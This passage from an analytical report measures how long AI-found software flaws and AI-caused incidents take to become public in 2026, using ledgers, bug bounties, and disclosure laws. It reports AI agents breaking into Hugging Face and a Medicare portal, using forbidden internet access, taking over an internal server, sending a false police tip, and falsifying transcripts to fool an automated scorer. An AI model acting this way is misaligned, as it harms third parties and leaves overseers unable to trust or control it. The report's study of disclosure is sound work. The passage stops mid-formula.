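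Researchers seem to put little pressure on companies to loosen confidentiality and publication limits. In a survey by HackerOne (2023), only 9% of hackers said confidentiality agreements put them off a target, and 14% said being unable to publish did. The respondents were already willing to work with the platform, so the survey probably missed some of the strongest objectors.

### wp2shell and paid early warning

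Some firms sell early warning of flaws they have found but not yet published. Searchlight Cyber promises to give customers of its Assetnote product checks for flaws that its researchers discover, "often weeks or months before public disclosure". In July 2026 it provided early checks for wp2shell, an attack that let anyone take over a standard WordPress site without logging in.

An AI model did most of the technical work. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), the researcher Adam Kues describes adapting a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematical problem. Kues gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the WordPress source code without its change history, told it not to look for hints online, and had it run up to four agents at once. The model found a way to read a site's database without a password. When Kues tested this on a fresh WordPress installation,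 the model retrieved the administrator's email address within minutes.

Kues then asked whether the flaw could lead to a full takeover, and about four hours later the model had a working method. The whole search took just over ten hours and used about $25 of a subscription. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing the report to WordPress. This is good evidence that the model could find and exploit a serious flaw once a person had chosen the target and set the conditions. Kues gave it less specific guidance than Calif's researchers gave their model in the PHP2Shell audit.

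The evidence for the model's role comes from Searchlight, which uses the case in its marketing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* also draws on Kues's report. Calif and another firm, Hacktron, independently reproduced the attack, which confirms the flaw but not how Kues found it. Kues published the full prompt, so others can repeat the search on the old version of WordPress, but a newer model might succeed only because it saw the answer in training.

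WordPress released its patch on 17 July. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the firm notified its customers two days earlier ("more than two days" in another passage), so they could start protecting their sites by about 15 July. Searchlight published a short advisory and a checking tool with the patch but withheld the full account until 20 July, when other people's attack code was already circulating.

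Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress, also gave its paying customers an advantage. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that they received protection on 17 July, while free users had to wait until 16 August under Wordfence's "standard 30-day delay". Wordfence saw the first probing at 23:29 UTC on the day of the patch and a clear attempt at database access 13 minutes later. Free users went without the firewall rule for about four weeks of attacks, though they could install the WordPress patch, which was the better protection. Searchlight's customers learned of a flaw that the public didn't know about, but Wordfence's delay withheld no evidence of what AI can do, because the flaw was already public.

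A firm that sells early warning benefits from a longer private period, but there is no sign that Searchlight prolonged this one. It found the flaw in July and had told customers by about 15 July, so the full account came out between 5 and 19 days after discovery, much less than the 81 days for PHP2Shell. If customers sometimes get checks months ahead, as Searchlight advertises, they know more about recent AI results than anyone who relies on the public record.

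Firms can also buy findings from outsiders. Wordfence pays bounties only for flaws that the researcher has submitted to nobody else, and the researcher may not publish details until Wordfence has finished its disclosure process.

### AISLE's published counts

A firm that sells AI security tools has to show customers that its tools work, and it can't do that with confidential results. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post from AISLE, explains that the company chose to test its system on well-known open-source projects because it considered existing benchmarks inadequate and because maintainers would decide independently whether a report deserved a CVE number. AISLE's main showcase was OpenSSL. The next table lists the results counted in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026), with OpenSSL's severity ratings.

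| OpenSSL release | CVEs credited to AISLE | All CVEs in the release | Severity of AISLE's CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 4 | 2 moderate, 1 low |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 high, 1 moderate, 10 low |
| 7 April 2026 | 5 | 7 | 5 low |

Sixteen of the 20 flaws were low severity. But OpenSSL's ratings are strict, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored one of the low-rated April flaws 9.1 out of 10. OpenSSL had accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of the flaws, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists an AISLE researcher as one of the finders of another flaw in June.

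Outsiders can check much of this. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) gives the report dates for ten of the January flaws, which were published between 37 and 138 days after they were reported, with a median of 44.5 days. OpenSSL (2026) published one of the April flaws, the one Anthropic also found, 91 days after AISLE reported it.

The time before the report can also be bounded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) dates the start of AISLE's work on OpenSSL to August 2025. If that is right, none of the January flaws had a lag longer than 179 days, and the one with the longest wait had a lag of between 138 and 179 days, which is an unusually narrow range for an AI finding.

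The January advisory credits people at "Aisle Research" and does not mention AI. AISLE disclosed the AI's role itself on the day of the release, so attribution was not delayed, but readers have to trust the company on how much the AI did. AISLE says the AI makes the discoveries, while people choose the targets, oversee the system and review its reports on high-profile projects. The company does not say how many reports OpenSSL rejected, so the success rate is unknown.

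AISLE's comparison with Anthropic on FreeBSD is less informative. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) counts three flaws for each company. FreeBSD published AISLE's three on 29 April 2026. Anthropic had only two in April, so Fort adds the March flaw that Anthropic used to introduce Mythos Preview to reach three.

Colin Percival of FreeBSD counted six of April's eight advisories as AI findings, but only the two for flaws Anthropic reported credit an AI system by name. Fort writes that AISLE follows Anthropic's practice of disclosing its use of AI, but FreeBSD credits the flaws AISLE found to "Joshua Rogers of AISLE Research Team". A reader would need to know what AISLE does to recognise these as AI results.

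Fort also claims that Anthropic did not find or report AISLE's flaws. FreeBSD's credits support the claim that Anthropic did not report them, but the same flaws could have been among Anthropic's thousands of unreviewed candidates. AISLE also had more than ten other FreeBSD findings that were not yet public. A tally of advisories therefore compares what the two companies had published by the end of April, which may differ from what they had found.

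### XBOW's bug bounty record

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, so its customers' results are mostly private. The first flaws it published were ones its agent had found by reading open-source code. People then asked how the agent would do against live systems whose code it could not read. XBOW's customers may have known the answer, but to test the agent publicly, the company entered it in HackerOne's public and private programmes.

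By about June 2025, the agent had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a total of nearly 1,060 reports and breaks down most of them. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. Of the other reports, 208 were duplicates, 209 were merely informative, 36 did not apply, and the rest were awaiting a decision.

The five groups with a decision add up to 886 reports, the same total Lbath and colleagues used for XBOW's 72% success rate. That rate is correct only if duplicates count as successes, which is reasonable for measuring skill, since a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. But only 433 of the 886 reports (49%) were both accepted and new. XBOW also claims in the post that companies confirmed every submission as a real issue, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

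Outsiders can check little of this beyond the ranking. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups* (2026) notes that most of XBOW's reports are hidden and that its rank measured reputation, which depends on how many reports it submits and how many companies accept. XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024. A colleague of the post's author estimated from the leaderboard's categories that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting, a common web flaw that is fairly easy to find automatically. The author is building a company in the same field and so has an interest in playing down XBOW's success, but anyone could look up the earnings.

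XBOW promised blog posts about some of its favourite discoveries, but the breakdown of all the reports is better evidence of typical performance. Outsiders still have to rely on XBOW for that breakdown.

Other firms have copied the ranking claim. FireCompass (2026) advertises that its AI agents reached "the world's top three" on HackerOne for about $5,000 a month. The positions came from a leaderboard as it stood on 17 July 2026, filtered to US businesses and web applications. HackerOne recalculates its leaderboards daily and resets them each quarter, so checking the claim later requires a saved copy.

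### Open-source code and companies' own systems

Judging by these cases, AI results against open-source code become public more often than results against companies' own systems. Anyone can read an open-source fix, and a firm like AISLE can promote the finding as soon as the project publishes it. But closed products also get public notices when customers have to install a patch. One of the few discoveries XBOW named was in GlobalProtect, remote-access software from Palo Alto Networks that ran on more than 2,000 exposed machines.

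Microsoft needed no client's permission to publish results for its own closed code, and it had a security product to promote. Its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. The system also found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and all of those in another. Outsiders can't rerun the private test, but they can compare the system's 88.45% score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of known flaws, with other systems' scores.

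The main exception for live systems also involves Microsoft. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026) describes three critical flaws that XBOW's agent found in Microsoft's cloud services without access to the source code. One was in a pricing system for devices and two were in Bing. All three could let an attacker run code on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft gave them CVE numbers and credited XBOW in March 2026 for the pricing flaw, so findings from a company's own systems can become public evidence.

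XBOW withheld the technical details of the flaws at Microsoft's request and gave no date for releasing them. Readers can see that Microsoft accepted the flaws as critical, but not how the agent found them or how much help it had. Waisman says this was the first time an autonomous AI found critical flaws in Microsoft's cloud. Nobody outside Microsoft can verify that claim, because an earlier tester might have done the same and been bound to secrecy.

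Even this case does not show an AI system moving through a company's network while defenders try to stop it. Such results come mainly from penetration tests, which are the most confidential kind of security work. Their absence from the public record is weak evidence either way, because confidentiality hides failed tests as well as successful ones.

Marketing only partly makes up for this. It can lead a firm to credit its AI system without delay, as AISLE did in January, but it can't make a client publish. It also encourages firms to work on well-known open-source projects. Public evidence of AI finding flaws in code can therefore grow quickly while evidence of AI breaching defended companies hardly changes.

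### Why this lag has no upper limit

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw can usually publish after a set date, even if the vendor objects. Publishing the results of a confidential test requires the client's permission, which the client may never give. A flaw in the client's own systems may never need a public patch, and a competitor is unlikely to rediscover it without permission to test those systems.

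Some findings may go to buyers who want them kept secret. According to Kues's post, exploit brokers pay $500,000 for an attack like wp2shell, which cost about $25 to find. If Kues had sold it, the public might have learned of the flaw only when someone else found it or noticed an attack, and would probably not have learned that an AI model had found it first.

An average publication delay is meaningless if most findings are never published. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, 89.6% of the bounty reports were unpublished. If companies never publish them, the reports have no median delay, because half of them would have to be published for one to exist, and their mean delay is infinite.

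Leaving out the unpublished findings gives a number, but a misleading one. Suppose an AI system makes four findings in open-source code, each with a lag of 60 days, and six in confidential tests. The average for the published findings is 60 days. If the six become public after five years, the average for all ten is

(4 × 60 + 6 × 1,825) / 10 = 1,119 days

If they take ten years, it is 2,214 days. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed end date, and most of the contracts have no end date. An estimate of the lag should therefore cover only findings on a path to publication, with their share of all findings reported separately. Nobody has published that share for AI penetration tests.

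## Reports of attacks carried out by or with AI systems

Client contracts keep the results of most penetration tests confidential, but they don't cover attacks that nobody commissioned. When an AI system breaks into a real organisation, the incident can become public evidence of what the system can do against live defences. This evidence reaches the public differently from a vulnerability report, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. Once the developer or the victim notices it, they still have to investigate, tell the others affected and decide whether to publish, and no disclosure deadline applies to any of these steps.

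The model's developer usually has the best records of an attack. Besides its general reasons for withholding findings, it has an interest in not looking careless. But victims and governments can publish without its consent, and in two of the four cases below they published before it did.

### Four cases and their dates

The earliest case is a spying campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

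The other three cases happened during developers' own training and testing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder while Anthropic was having it perform tasks on random web pages. The tip became public in the same way, although it was not a hack.

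| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Victim or government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | No start date given | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | November 2025 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 9 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

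The Medicare dates are in US time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June and OpenAI's email on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the two by using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email, but the gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

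The next table gives the number of days between the dates. The Hugging Face row starts on 11 July and ends with OpenAI's statement.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Unknown | Up to about 10 | At least 37 | 47–76, plus the time before detection |
| Medicare portal | 55 at most | 28 at least | 14 | 97 |
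| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

Detection took about 135 of the 190 days (71%) in the three cases with a known start. In the espionage case, the wait between notice and publication was the longest stage that outsiders can measure.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

Detection accounted for a larger share of the total delay for the police tip than for any other incident. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own logs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. The delay was actually 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for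 the first 72. Telling the police on the day it found the tip would have shortened the delay by nine days, while checking the logs within a week of the test would have shortened it by more than two months.

The Hugging Face break-in became public quickly because the company detected it itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, and that the company did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to other agent activity on its internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the investigation that followed led the company on 20 July to connect its own agents with the break-in. Without that alert, the public might not have learned whose AI system was responsible.

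OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to one of the hacking tests and decided to let the test continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal server running JFrog software, and they shut the server down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The technical report acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

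OpenAI reported a software flaw to JFrog on 6 July, one day after the second alert. Security staff have a well-practised routine for reporting vulnerabilities to suppliers, but there was no similar routine for telling anyone that the company's own agents had found and used the flaw. OpenAI said nothing publicly about those agents until 21 July.

The Hugging Face case prompted developers to search old records, where they found the other cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, that its models had compromised systems at three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Evidently, a developer can search many records quickly once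 it has a reason to look.

But Anthropic's search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company came across them and found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic dates that incident to January, so it went undetected for six to eight months, longer than any case in the table. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

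Developers' searches of old logs distort any count of incidents by date of publication. At least two of the incidents that came to light between July and October had happened in January and June. Part of the increase in announcements came from these searches, so the increase alone does not show that AI systems suddenly became more dangerous. Trends should be judged by when the incidents happened.

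More incidents are probably unpublished or little known. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, though these were not necessarily break-ins, and METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. The detection times above are probably shorter than the true average because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed.

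### Investigating and deciding to publish

OpenAI waited at least 28 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to complete its investigation first so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

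OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in shows that it could have disclosed the Medicare breach sooner. OpenAI (2026) published "preliminary findings" one day after connecting the Hugging Face attack to its own systems, and promised a full report later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could not have kept its involvement secret for long, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach.

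The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days of the Medicare delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, Australian time. The prime minister's office first heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public at the United Nations. His complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) is fair about the first 83 days of the delay.

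Most of this detail is public only because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, two months after Albanese's announcement. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the threat of someone else publishing may have had some effect even without a deadline.

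Anthropic spent ten days investigating the espionage campaign, banning accounts and notifying those affected. It published its report between 37 and 66 days later, a range that is wide because the report gives only the month. Anthropic does not explain the wait. It had to write the report and was coordinating with authorities, who may have wanted time. Many embargoes on software flaws are justified by the victims' need for a quick fix, but that reason is weaker here because Anthropic had already closed the accounts it had identified.

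The espionage figures are also a minimum because Anthropic does not say when the group began. It says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, so the campaign must have gone on for some time before mid-September. There was a similar delay with an earlier campaign, which Anthropic identified in June 2025 and reported later that summer.

With the police tip, only two days passed between notice and publication. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each US government agency involved in its incidents. Anthropic's announcement of the tip also covered forms that a model had submitted to another government website. Outsiders could check the tip with the Philadelphia police, who confirmed it, but had nobody to ask about the forms because Anthropic did not name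 that website.

### How far outsiders can check the reports

Incident reports rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to reproduce what the AI system did, so readers depend on accounts from the victim, the developer or an investigator with access to the records. In the Hugging Face case, all three kinds of account eventually became available.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, five days after the break-in began, showed that an AI system could move through a real company's internal systems. OpenAI's statement on 21 July identified the models responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a more restricted form. Other executives demanded more details, and on 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provided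 independent confirmation on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. That concern is reasonable, but it could soften the wording of such reports.

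The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not how OpenAI had detected and investigated the incident, so METR did not check the date of 19 July. The other detection dates, 12 August for Medicare and 28 September for the police tip, also come from the developers, whereas victims or public documents confirm when the notices arrived. Outsiders are therefore least able to verify the longest part of the delay. If a developer had noticed an incident earlier than it says, the total delay would be the same, but more of it would be the developer's choice.

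OpenAI's technical report also describes events that the July statement left out. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. The public learned of this more than 56 days later, and might have waited much longer if Hugging Face had not caught the later break-in.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. As amended, it covers much the same kinds of incident as the California law.

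An ordinary break-in does not automatically count. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

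The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the four cases caused reported harm on that scale or any reported injury, so none fits the first three categories. The espionage campaign also took place before the law took effect.

The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to the fourth category. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may or may not count as deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. A regulator would also have to decide whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is no comparable finding of deception for the Medicare breach or the police tip.

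Suppose that both deadlines had applied to all three of the 2026 cases, and that the notice had gone to the victim.

| Case | Detected | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | 9 September |
| Hugging Face | 19 July | 22 July | 3 August | 20 July |
| False police tip | 28 September | 1 October | 13 October | 7 October |

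The 72-hour limit would have cut the wait for notice from 83 days to 58 in the Medicare case and from 81 to 75 for the police tip. The 15-day limit would have shortened only the Medicare wait, by 13 days. Both limits start too late to shorten the time before detection, and a strict limit could discourage a developer from searching its old logs.

A broader definition might have helped more than a shorter limit. If the law had covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server, a 72-hour limit starting on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The state would have had a warning, though officials might not have recognised the takeover's importance any sooner than OpenAI's managers did.

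Even an incident that meets the definition need not become public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised, combined information. An incident reported in January could therefore go without any public mention until the following year, and the summary might not identify the developer, the model or the victim. New York's 72-hour deadline for incidents and the Chinese and EU deadlines for software flaws likewise apply to reports to the authorities, and don't set when the public must be told.

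## How long the lag is, measured and estimated

Most AI findings that have become public did so within five months. For twelve findings in Anthropic's ledger, the first public notice came between 7 and 149 days after the earliest recorded date, with a median of about 50 days. These figures exclude findings that are still private, so the typical lag must be longer. Anthropic said in May that disclosed vulnerabilities are "a lagging indicator" of what AI models can do.

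### Twelve findings from Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes a card with a timeline for each finding it reveals. According to the ledger, the timelines for all twelve findings start between 19 and 30 March 2026. The findings are not a random sample, and the dates on the cards come from Anthropic, so they are worth comparing with notices from other sources.

The longest delays came after maintainers had patched the flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) covers a high-severity flaw in a data compression library. Trail of Bits reported it on 27 March and the maintainers patched it the same day, but Anthropic did not disclose it until 17 August, 143 days later. Under the policy of waiting about 45 days after a patch, the details would have come out around 11 May. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MHV0A2SD · freetype2* (2026) shows a longer delay, 149 days, for a flaw in FreeType that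 the maintainers fixed the day after it was reported.

Neither card lists a CVE or GitHub identifier, so the ledger was probably the first public notice of both flaws. Anyone could have read the changed code in March, but few people would have had a reason to look. The c-blosc2 card adds little to the code change, with a one-sentence description of the flaw, no location, and a note that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. Outsiders may have waited even longer than the ledger's reveal dates suggest, because Garrity found that those dates did not match the days on which entries appeared. If both cards first appeared in the 26 August update, the waits were 152 and 158 days.

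For other findings, the ledger overstates the public's wait. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* covers an encryption flaw that Anthropic logged on 29 March and revealed on 20 May, 52 days later. Two more wolfSSL cards, *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* and *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, have the same start and end dates. But wolfSSL had released version 5.9.1 with many security fixes on 8 April, as Solar Designer (2026) noted in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*. The CVE record for the encryption flaw, MITRE's *wolfSSL ARIA-GCM TLS 1.2/DTLS 1.2 GCM nonce reuse* (2026), came out the next day, so the public waited 10 or 11 days.

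All three wolfSSL cards give 7 May as the patch date, 29 days after the release. Two of them also list version 5.9.1 as containing the fix, which contradicts their own timelines.

Anthropic's dates for the report and disclosure of a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, are both too late. *ANT-2026-HY56VRSB · nginx* dates the report to 20 March and both the patch and the disclosure to 20 May, a lag of 61 days. However, Arutyunyan had written the fix by 16 March (*Dav*, 2026), and credited Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Lutra Security's *NGINX ngx_http_dav_module vulnerability* (2026) dates the CVE record to 24 March. Mythos Preview found the flaw, and Anthropic's staff first had that model on 24 February. The discovery therefore fell between 24 February and 16 March, which makes the lag before the CVE record appeared 8 to 28 days.

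Anthropic published a second hash commitment for the same nginx flaw on 5 April. The flaw had already been public for 12 days, so the second hash could not show that Anthropic knew about it before it became public. Anthropic later marked the entry as a duplicate (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VS18SA90 · nginx/nginx* (2026)).

These errors also cast doubt on some of the 18 cases in which maintainers seemed to have patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. For example, the nginx project credited Claude in a fix written four days before the ledger's report date. Other people probably found some of the 18 flaws independently, as VulnCheck suggested.

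OpenSSL has the most complete timeline because the sealed document includes a discovery date. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* gives these intervals:

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | 28 March to 28 May | 61 |
| Report to patch | 28 May to 8 June | 11 |
| Patch to ledger reveal | 8 June to 17 August | 70 |
| Total | 28 March to 17 August | 142 |

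The wait before the report was more than five times as long as the repair. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447 openssl* (2026) dates its entry for the flaw to 27 May, a day before Anthropic's report date, so either Anthropic's date is slightly late or someone else had also reported the flaw. Red Hat's description explains what triggers the flaw. If OpenSSL published similar details with its patch, the public waited 72 days for them, and the ledger's reveal came 70 days later.

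Reporting also took longer than repair for three flaws in FreeRDP, a program for using a computer remotely. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ · freerdp/freerdp*, *ANT-2026-HN9XZXJ9 · freerdp* and *ANT-2026-H97FY6C8 · freerdp* show that Anthropic logged all three on 24 March and Trail of Bits reported them on 30 April, 37 days later. The maintainers then took 7 to 13 days to patch them. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6DSMTXZ8 · mastodon* shows that a flaw in the social network software Mastodon was reported 24 days after it was logged and patched 22 days after that.

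The ledger's reveal date for Mastodon seems accurate. Wiz reports that Mastodon published its advisory for a related Claude finding on 20 May, the day Anthropic revealed both findings. The next table compares the ledger's lag with the time to the earliest public notice for all twelve findings, including the FreeBSD flaw, which became public a week after it was reported.

| Finding | Ledger start | Ledger reveal | Ledger lag in days | Earliest public notice | Days to that notice |
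|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 19 March | 2 June | 75 | 26 March | At least 7 |
| nginx | 20 March | 20 May | 61 | 24 March | At least 8 |
| wolfSSL (three) | 29 March | 20 May | 52 | 8–9 April | 10–11 |
| FreeRDP (three) | 24 March | 20 May | 57 | 7–20 May | 44–57 |
| Mastodon | 30 March | 20 May | 51 | 20 May | 51 |
| OpenSSL | 28 March | 17 August | 142 | 8 June | 72 |
| c-blosc2 | 27 March | 17 August | 143 | 17 August | 143 |
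| FreeType | 21 March | 17 August | 149 | 17 August | 149 |

For half of the findings, the ledger's reveal came 41 to 70 days after the flaw became public. It is better to check the project's own advisory before using the ledger to measure the lag.

The start dates are harder to check. The sealed documents for c-blosc2, FreeType and the three wolfSSL flaws have creation times within 20 seconds of each other on 29 March, and the three FreeRDP documents have creation times within 24 seconds of each other on 24 March. Anthropic evidently entered the documents in batches, so a model could have found any of these flaws days or weeks earlier. Trail of Bits had already reported the c-blosc2 and FreeType flaws before their documents were created. For OpenSSL, the discovery date in the sealed document is 52 days earlier than the first date on the card's timeline.

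Anthropic has since changed the label for this date from "Reported to tracker" to "Discovered or logged" and warns that the new date can be earlier. It has also moved the ledger from Pacific Time to UTC, so some dates are a day later than in older copies.

As with the FreeBSD flaw, the date staff got access to the model limits how wrong these lag estimates can be. Staff got access to Mythos Preview 33 days before the batch of 29 March. If the model found the wolfSSL flaws on that first day, their lag was 43 or 44 days. The same assumption gives a lag of 174 days for c-blosc2 and FreeType.

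### Lags by channel

The next table adds the other dated cases. The lags are measured from different starting points because outsiders can't always tell when an AI system made a finding or began an attack.

| Channel | Dated cases | Range | Measured from | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic findings with a public notice from the project | 10 | 7–72 days | Discovery, logging or report | Most end dates are firm; start dates may be weeks late |
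| Anthropic findings fixed without a CVE number (c-blosc2, FreeType, Ghostscript) | 3 | 134–149 days | Report | Anthropic's records only |
| PHP2Shell | 1 | 81 days | Discovery | Several organisations confirm the later dates |
| AISLE's January flaws in OpenSSL | 10 | 37–138 days | Report | OpenSSL published both dates |
| wp2shell | 1 | 5–19 days | Discovery | The finder's account; the patch date is public |
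| Incidents during AI developers' tests | 3 | 10–97 days | Event | Detection dates come from the developers |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | 1 | At least 47–76 days | Detection | No start date |
| Candidates waiting for outside review | 0 | 1.8–4.3 years to clear the queue | Joining the queue | An estimate from totals |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | 0 | No end date | Unknown | The companies withheld the dates |
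| Confidential tests for clients | 0 | No limit | Unknown | Contracts, with no dated results |

An average of these rows would mean little, because the number of cases in each row reflects how easy they are to date, which has little to do with how common they are. The ledger accounts for 13 of the 29 dated cases because Anthropic publishes timelines, and confidential tests account for none.

Two to three months is a reasonable central estimate for findings that follow the ordinary route from discovery to a public notice. PHP2Shell took 81 days, and the OpenSSL flaw in Anthropic's ledger took 72. Google Project Zero's corrected median repair time is similar, at 71 days, although it is counted from the report rather than from discovery and covers flaws found by any method. The lag can be as short as a week or two when the finder reports at once and the maintainer responds quickly. If nobody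 publishes a notice, five months can pass even after a one-day repair.

### Why the visible lags are too short

A finding enters the public record only once it is published, so the recent findings in it can have only short lags, an effect statisticians call right truncation. If a model found a flaw 60 days ago and the flaw is already public, the lag was at most 60 days. A flaw found the same day but with a lag of 150 days is not yet in the record.

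Anthropic had revealed eight of the twelve cards by 22 May, when the ledger opened. By the ledger's dates, their average lag was 55 days and the longest was 61. An estimate of about two months, made that day, would have been too low because four findings just as old were still secret. Anthropic revealed those between June and August, which raised the average to 79 days and the maximum to 149. Any finding from March that is still secret will raise both again once revealed.

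Growth in the number of findings makes the bias worse. Suppose that the number of findings a day doubles every g days. Those coming out today after a lag of ℓ days date from a time when models were producing fewer findings, by a factor of

2^(ℓ/g)

Long lags are therefore underrepresented among the findings published on any given day. As an invented example, suppose that half of all findings take 30 days to become public, half take 180, and discoveries double every 90 days. The true average lag is 105 days. Among the findings published today, the 30-day group has a weight of 2^(−30/90), or 0.79, and the 180-day group has a weight of 2^(−180/90), or 0.25. The average that outsiders see is

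(0.79 × 30 + 0.25 × 180) / (0.79 + 0.25) ≈ 66 days

This is 37% too low, even though every published date is correct. Lags measured soon after a jump in discoveries, such as the apparent fivefold rise in Anthropic's new candidates in the autumn, are especially suspect.

### Correcting the count

The same reasoning gives a way to estimate how many findings are still hidden. Let n be the number of published findings that an AI system made a days ago, and let F(a) be the share of findings that should be public by that age. The estimated total is

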